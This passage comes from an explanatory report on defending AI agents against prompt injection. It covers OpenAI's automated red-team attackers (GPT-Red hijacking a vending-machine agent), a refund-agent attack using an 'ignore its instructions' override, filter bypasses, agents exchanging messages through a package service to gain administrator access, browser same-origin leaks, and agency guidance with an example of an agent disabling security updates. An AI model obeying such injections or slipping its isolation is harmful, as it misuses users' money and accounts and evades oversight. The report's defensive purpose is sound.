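Human red teams are slow and expensive, so developers have begun training models to do some of the work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's actions and hidden reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting a final version, and reinforcement learning rewards it for successful attacks.

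OpenAI's system has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's hidden reasoning. The system found attack strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a hostile email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

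OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It has also strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and it uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. Retraining makes failure less likely, but the agent can still send mail. OpenAI also advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts where possible, which limits what the agent can do.

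OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger successor, trained against a varied group of defending models that improved at the same time. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from the earlier public injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that this made the model more robust without reducing its ordinary abilities.

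GPT-Red also attacked an Andon Labs agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then used the successful attacks on the real agent. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The vending machine had a minimum allowed price of $0.50, and the attack stayed within it. A limit enforced outside the model can therefore work as designed and still allow almost the entire loss. A better rule would tie each item's minimum price to what the machine's operator paid for it. Retraining the agent might prevent this attack, but the finding is also a reason to correct the limit.

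### Comparing the fixes

A rough estimate of losses can help a company choose between a fix that reduces the number of successful attacks and one that limits the damage from each. If a company expects ten successful attacks a year on its payments agent, at $20,000 each, its expected annual loss is $200,000.

A filter that stops 80% of the attacks lets two through and leaves a loss of $40,000. A $500 cap on payments without approval doesn't stop any of the ten attacks, but reduces the total loss to $5,000. This assumes that each attack makes one payment and that the approver refuses every fraudulent request above the cap. Other assumptions can reverse the ranking:

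| Assumption | Loss with the filter | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Attackers adapt, and the filter stops only 30% | $140,000 | $5,000 |
| Each attack can make 12 payments of $500 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Each attack requests $20,000, and the approver accepts 24% of the requests | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Half the attacks steal data instead, at the same cost | $40,000 | $102,500 |

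The 24% is roughly the share of unsafe requests that people approved with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. In general, if the filter stops a share *f* of attacks that cost *L* each, and an attack can make *m* unapproved payments up to a cap *c*, the cap leaves the smaller loss when

*mc* < (1 − *f*)*L*

With the original figures, the right-hand side is $4,000, so the cap does better if an attack can make fewer than eight payments of $500. If an attack can make only one payment, the filter would have to stop more than 97.5% of attacks to do better than the cap.

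The fixes also have running costs. Under the original estimates, the cap saves $35,000 more than the filter. If the company makes 7,000 legitimate payments above $500 a year and each approval takes $5 of staff time, the approvals cancel out that difference. This calculation treats the filter as free, but a filter that blocks genuine invoices also costs money.

Red teaming improves some of these estimates more than others. Testers can find out whether an attack can make a second payment or reach data that the cap doesn't protect. They can also measure how often an approver makes mistakes, though approvers may behave differently when they know about the test. They can't predict how many criminals will attack next year. When that number is very uncertain, a known limit on the total loss is valuable even if the filter looks slightly better on average.

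The company can also use both. If the filter catches 80% of attacks and the cap limits each remaining loss to $500, the expected loss falls to $1,000.

### What test results leave out

Red-teaming can find flaws in a system but can't prove that none remain. The adaptive-attack study of twelve defences showed that a defence can stop a fixed attack and still fail against attacks adapted to it.

Fixed test sets also become less informative as developers train against known attacks. OpenAI reports that its latest model scored above 97% on several of the company's own injection benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Attackers change their methods too. In March 2026, OpenAI observed that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resembled social engineering, which a test set full of simple commands to ignore earlier instructions would not cover.

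An attack's success rate applies only to the model and harness it was measured on. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that upgrades its model therefore can't keep using the old rate. Changes to tools and permissions can matter just as much, so OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy.

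The details of a test can also make a vulnerable system look safe. While investigating the Claude Code leak, Embrace The Red found that Claude refused to contact well-known security-testing sites but would contact an ordinary domain. A tester who used only those sites might have concluded that the leak was impossible. Testers should use destinations and documents that the model is unlikely to recognise.

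Some findings never reach the people who need them. According to SecurityWeek, the second bug in Claude Code's network sandbox got no public vulnerability number and wasn't mentioned in the release notes. The first bug did get a number, but Anthropic assigned it to an underlying software library that many users wouldn't recognise. Aonan Guan, who reported the second bug, objected that companies with the faulty setting had no way to know their sandbox had been off.

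Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second bug before Guan's report, and that the fix was visible in the library's public code. But few customers follow every code change in a component, so a lack of published flaws is weak evidence that a product is safe. Companies should test the boundaries they rely on in their own configuration.

### Continuous tests of invariants

One round of red teaming describes a system at one moment, while models, tools and settings keep changing. In continuous agentic testing, attacking agents repeatedly try to break a list of invariants. For the invoice assistant, the list might include:

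- No payment reaches an unregistered account.
- No supplier receives another supplier's prices.
- A spreadsheet script can't open a network connection.
- A cancelled task can't start another payment.

Each test needs a detector that doesn't rely on the attacking agent's report. The company can plant a fake price in the test database and watch for it in outgoing messages, or compare the test bank's record with the vendor register. When an attack succeeds, engineers save the steps as a repeatable test. The attacking agent then looks for other ways to break the same invariant, which automates part of the search for attack routes that share a cause.

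OpenAI's existing security teams carry out the first tests of this kind, and the company is working towards more autonomous attacks that run continuously. The tests will cover shared services and infrastructure settings as well as individual controls. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly check its defences, and tripwires that raise an alarm when an intruder touches a decoy.

Continuous testing can miss an invariant that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's old environment would have passed a test that only checked for direct internet access, even though agents were exchanging messages through the package service. The company also had to state that separate runs must not communicate.

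Short tests can miss problems that develop slowly. In that incident, an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, the first message followed on 12 May, and agents gained administrator access on 26 June. Starting each morning with an empty copy of the service would have removed the shared material that later agents used. Some tests therefore need to run for weeks and keep their state, while others should start clean so that engineers can reproduce the results.

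The test environment may also differ from the real one. For example, testers can't discover that refunds bypass the gateway if their copy of the system lacks the refund tool. An attacking agent may share blind spots with the model it tests, especially if the same developer trained both, so human testers and other models remain useful. Some failures don't break any exact rule. For example, the assistant could pay a registered supplier for goods that never arrived without violating any invariant on the list above.

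A red-team agent is itself dangerous because it has hacking tools and is built to get past controls. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a hostile target can take over such an agent and use it against its operator. A company that uses one every day should run it in a disposable worker with no real credentials and enforce its network limits from outside that worker.

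## How do the choices fit together in a real system?

Google has published designs for two agents. One handles little besides refunds for a shop, while the other works inside the Chrome browser and can act on almost any website its user can. Both designs combine fixed rules, isolation and checks on individual actions. The refund agent's design can rely mostly on the rules, but the Chrome agent's has to leave many decisions to models and users.

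### A $10,000 refund on a $149 order

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes an open-source customer-support agent. The agent reads a customer's return request, writes a short Python script to calculate any restocking deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation. In the example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and print the host's environment variables, which often contain access keys.

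Three layers outside the model protect the shop:

- A gateway applies fixed rules to text on its way to the model and to updates on their way to the database.
- A gVisor sandbox runs each generated script with no network connection, 64 MB of memory and a five-second time limit.
- The agent signs every database write with its own key, and the database rejects a write if the signature doesn't match.

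The customer's request first reaches the gateway's text filter, which looks for a few suspicious phrases and the figure "10,000.00". The filter in the published code misses this request because it differs from the nearest phrase by one word and gives the amount without decimals. Google's automated test still passes because it uses a different wording that matches.

Suppose the model then complies. Its script prints only the sandbox's own environment variables, which don't include the shop's keys, and it has no network connection to send anything out. But neither the sandbox nor the signature stops the $10,000 refund, because the sandbox has no effect on refunds and the agent signs this one with its genuine key. Signatures show which agent wrote a record and whether it was changed later, such as by an intruder changing a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, but not whether the refund was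 correct.

The gateway's check on database updates is what stops the payout. It refuses any update to the orders table that doesn't contain "149.00".

This rule is good enough for a demonstration but not for a real shop. It searches for text instead of comparing amounts, so it would allow a refund of $9,149.00 and block a correct refund of $126.65 after a 15% restocking deduction. A production rule would look up what the customer paid, subtract earlier refunds and compare the result with the requested refund, much as the invoice assistant's gateway does. The rule would also be safer inside the database's guard, because the guard in the published code checks the signature but not the amount, so a signed write that bypassed the gateway would succeed.

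With those corrections, the shop would have a guarantee that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, as long as the guard works and its records are right. The text filter can't offer a comparable guarantee, even though it is also ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. It checks the wording of a request, which a customer can change indefinitely, whereas the guard checks the amount of the refund.

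### Chrome's layers

The agent in Chrome has a much wider job. Google launched it as auto browse for paying US subscribers in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* lists travel research, online forms, expense reports and invoice review among its intended tasks.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which a planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. Parker accepts that reading these pages makes the model inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, so several other layers limit what it can do.

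The main structural limit is two lists of sites for each task. The agent can only read the sites on the first list, but can both read and act on those on the second. If a user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only while the grocery shop allows clicks and typing. When the planner tries to add a site, a separate gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This function never sees web content, so malicious text in a recipe can't directly influence it. If that text leads the planner to request the user's webmail, the gating function should reject the site as irrelevant.

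Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Like the gating function, it receives only a description of the action, not the pages. As with Claude Code's reviewer, this keeps injections away from it but limits what it can detect. For example, it may approve a click that adds an item to a basket even if a fake review led the planner to choose that item.

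The layers provide different kinds of protection:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Lists of permitted sites | A firm limit once a site is off the list, but a model decides which sites belong on it |
| Addresses written by the model must be known and public | A firm limit on leaking data through a newly invented web address |
| Confirmation before banking, medical and other listed sites | A certain prompt for sites on the list, though the user may approve by mistake |
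| Stored passwords stay in the password manager | The model can't reveal them, but it can misuse an account once signed in |
| Pause before purchases, payments and messages | A lower probability of harm, because the agent has to recognise the moment |
| User Alignment Critic | A lower probability of harm |
| Injection classifier, and training against known attacks | A lower probability of harm |

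The site lists have the same weakness as Progent's generated policies, because the browser enforces whatever list the model approves.

Google's guardrail labels also need careful reading. In its advice to developers of browser agents, Google (2026) divides guardrails into deterministic and probabilistic ones, and it classes a system instruction about tools that return untrusted content as deterministic. The instruction may be the same every time, but the model may not always follow it.

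### How well the browser limits hold

Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme, host name and port. An agent can move data between origins without violating this policy, because it can read one page and type what it read into another.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. They carried out a complete cross-site data theft only on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions, so a successful prompt injection could have led to the same result. Chrome's design addresses this by hiding embedded pages from the model unless their site is on the reading list. But Parker reports that the first release tracked only the sites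 where the agent could act, which may explain why Chrome still met the preconditions.

Agentic browsers can enforce the boundary between sites more strictly with little slowdown. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, which labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. SOPGuard eliminated leaks between sites on the paper's benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

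However, a lot of harm can happen within a single site. In webmail, for example, the hostile message and the send button belong to the same origin. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 attacks on 28 linked practice websites. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The test included many attacks that SOPGuard was never meant to stop, so the result mainly shows how much harm a site boundary can't prevent.

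The SPIDES system applies information-flow control to parts of a page. A shop would mark its own prices as trusted, customer reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as private. Like FIDES, SPIDES hides the untrusted and private text from the planner and checks the labels before each click or keystroke. It blocked all 56 attacks and completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks.

That guarantee for open browsing depends on website operators labeling their pages, and on users listing the sites they trust and keeping accounts only on those. On a trusted site, SPIDES also has the same permissive default as Microsoft's agent framework, so if a shop forgets to label a review, SPIDES treats it as the shop's own words.

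All these limits also rely on the browser's own code. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes a flaw that Google patched in January 2026. A malicious extension with only basic permissions could take over Chrome's Gemini panel and use it to reach local files, the camera and the microphone. The attack didn't need to fool a model. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity Labs, a security company, demonstrated a different set of attacks in August that hijacked agents in five browsers, including Gemini in Chrome.

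### Why the narrow agent can have stricter rules

Before any customer writes in, the refund agent's designer knows that the agent needs to record one kind of refund and that the shop's own records contain the correct maximum. The rule can therefore be short and exact, and the shop has the authority to set it.

Chrome's designers don't know which sites a user will visit or what the buttons on those sites do. Zverev and colleagues point out that the same click tool can follow a link or delete an account, depending on the page. Chrome has no record of the right price for a hotel room, and a rule strict enough to block every bad purchase would also block most good ones.

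| | Refund agent | Agent in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A customer's request about an order | Pages on any site judged relevant, including reviews by strangers, and pages the user shares |
| Powers | Record a refund and run short calculations | Click, type and navigate, often in accounts where the user is signed in |
| Isolation | Scripts run in a gVisor sandbox with no network | Chrome's separation between sites, plus a list of permitted sites for each task |
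| Approval | A fixed rule decides, and Google describes no human step | A second model checks every action, and the user confirms sensitive ones |
| Remaining risk | False claims within the order's value, an error in the rule, or a route around it | Harm on a permitted site, a badly chosen site, a mistaken approval, or a flaw in the browser |

A company can somewhat restrict the broad agent. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes additions for businesses, including rules that block transfers of sensitive data and a browsing history that tags pages the agent opened in the background. The agent can also open only what the employee using it can open, though a hijacked agent could still misuse all of that access.

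Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes another agent, with stronger browser isolation. It browses in a small virtual machine in Google's cloud, which protects the user's computer but not the accounts that the user has signed in to. The agent hands control to the user at sign-in pages and is designed to ask before high-impact actions, even if the user has chosen "Always allow".

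Either design could do the invoice assistant's job. Berschadski suggests that finance teams use a browser agent to log in to billing sites and collect and reconcile invoices. The company would then not have to build a reader, a payer or a gateway. But it would lose the exact rule on payees unless the bank or payments service enforced it, and it would depend on a model to recognise a bad payment and a clerk to refuse it. A reasonable compromise is to let the browser agent fetch invoices and leave payment to the gateway.

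### What official bodies ask for

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It divides the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
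- Design and configuration risks include unvetted components, weak separation between environments, and permission checks that run only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover harmful shortcuts, misunderstood requests and manipulation. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and data, which can spread one fault through the whole system.
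- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions or scattered logs hide what caused an action and who is responsible for it.

One of the agencies' scenarios is close to the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries a trusted identity. The agencies file this under privilege risks, but the single review is also a configuration failure, and the misleading logs are an accountability failure. Because one incident can belong to several categories, they are best used as prompts for a review.

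The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Deployment should start with clearly defined tasks and expand in phases, with a way to withdraw access after failures. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Agents should not be able to write to their logs.

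Taken literally, this advice rules out an invoice assistant that pays suppliers by itself. The assistant could start by extracting fields for a clerk to check, and later draft payments for the clerk to release.

The guidance is less helpful for setting priorities. It lists dozens of practices without ranking them or estimating their benefits, so injection filters and trust scores for agents appear alongside hard limits on access. An architect with a limited budget must still work out which practices would prevent a particular loss.

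The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has so far collected opinions instead of setting requirements. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies to CAISI's public request for comments. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

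In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten reviewed the replies and found repeated requests for a deterministic policy layer, separate identities and limited credentials for agents, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and human oversight that increases with risk. Anthropic and Microsoft also argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The unwanted renewal of the document-signing subscription would be such a case.

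The replies are good evidence of what the industry would accept. They don't test whether the requested controls work.

### Do the limits give up too much?

A company that follows the agencies' advice may end up using agents only for the tasks where they add the least value. Conventional software can already process standard invoices. An agent is valuable because it can handle unusual ones, move between systems and finish the job without asking. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who favour stronger boundaries, acknowledge that the most restrictive browsers severely limit what their agents can do.

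Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, told CAISI it wants practical guidance that lets the country capture the full economic benefit of agents. BSA, which represents software companies, warned CAISI that fixed policies are hard to enforce on agents that switch between tools.

The agencies reply that autonomy amplifies the effect of every design flaw, wrong setting and gap in oversight. The five kinds of risk can also combine in ways that are hard to predict, and the methods for testing agents are still immature. An organisation can't yet establish that a powerful agent is safe enough, so it should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping low-value steps.

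They don't estimate how much value this gives up, and the amount varies a lot between tasks. Suppose a clerk spends three minutes releasing each of the invoice assistant's 40 daily payments, at £20 an hour. That costs £40 a day, or £2,400 over a trial of 60 working days. If the gateway limits losses to £20,000 a day and an attack would go unnoticed for one day, having the clerk release payments is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of such a loss during the trial by more than 12 percentage points. Without the gateway's limit, a single attack might cost £500,000, and a reduction of about half a percentage point would be enough.

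So strict rules can make autonomy acceptable. Once the gateway has capped the possible loss, the company has a good case for processing small payments without a clerk, even though the agencies would be more cautious. The objection is stronger for open browsing, where nobody can set an equally exact cap and the agencies' advice would exclude many of the tasks people most want to hand over.

CNAS's *Agent Security RFI*, a think tank's reply to CAISI, warns that without mature security frameworks, adoption may either stall from excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach. Phased deployment is a sensible response because each phase produces evidence about errors while the possible loss is still small. This only works if the company decides in advance what results would justify the next phase. Otherwise, it may expand the agent's powers just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

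### An order for the decisions

An architect can take the decisions in this order:

1. Decide whether the task needs an agent. A conventional program could handle invoices in a standard format and leave only the unusual ones to the assistant.
2. State which effects the company can't accept and how much it can afford to lose before someone intervenes.
3. List the inputs that outsiders can influence and the powers the task needs. Remove or separate powers until no hostile input can lead directly to an unacceptable effect.
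4. Write an exact rule for each serious effect that remains, and enforce it at the service that produces the effect. If no exact rule is possible, return to step 3 or plan for human approval.
5. Give the agent its own identity, with credentials that cover only this work.
6. Decide what untrusted text may influence, including text that arrives through tools, memory and other agents.
7. Choose how strongly to isolate the agent's code and which network destinations it can reach.
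8. Assign the remaining doubtful actions to a person or a second model.
9. Test the limits by attacking them, then release the agent in phases with a tested way to stop it.

Approval comes late because people review a few requests better than many, and every earlier step reduces the number they have to review. The two Google designs differ at step 4, where the refund agent has an exact rule for its most serious effect and therefore needs little approval. Chrome usually has no such rule, so it depends more on limiting sites at step 3 and checking actions at step 8.

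Later changes can undermine a decision that was right when the architect made it. The agencies recommend evaluating agents under different tools, models and levels of access, and each kind of change affects different steps:

| Change | What it may undermine | Return to |
|---|---|---|
| A higher payment limit or fewer approvals | The estimate of the largest possible loss | Step 2 |
| A new tool, or a new function in an existing one | The list of paths from hostile input to harm | Step 3 |
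| A new data source | Assumptions about who can write to the agent and who may read its output | Step 3 |
| New users, or another agent that relies on this one | Whose authority the agent uses, and who trusts its output | Step 5 |
| A new shared service or network route | The isolation boundary | Step 7 |
| A new model | Measured attack rates and the reliability of any model reviewer | Step 8 |
| An incident, a near miss or a flaw in a trusted component | The assumption that failed | The step that relied on it |

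A new model should require the least redesign. If replacing the model means rewriting the rules from step 4, the company was probably relying on the old model to enforce them.

Some of these changes happen without any decision by the company. A supplier can update a connected tool, and an administrator can add a network route for an unrelated project. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents came to trust the procurement agent's output although nobody had changed the agent itself. The company therefore needs automatic alerts when tools, permissions or connections change, and a fixed date for the next review even if no alert arrives.
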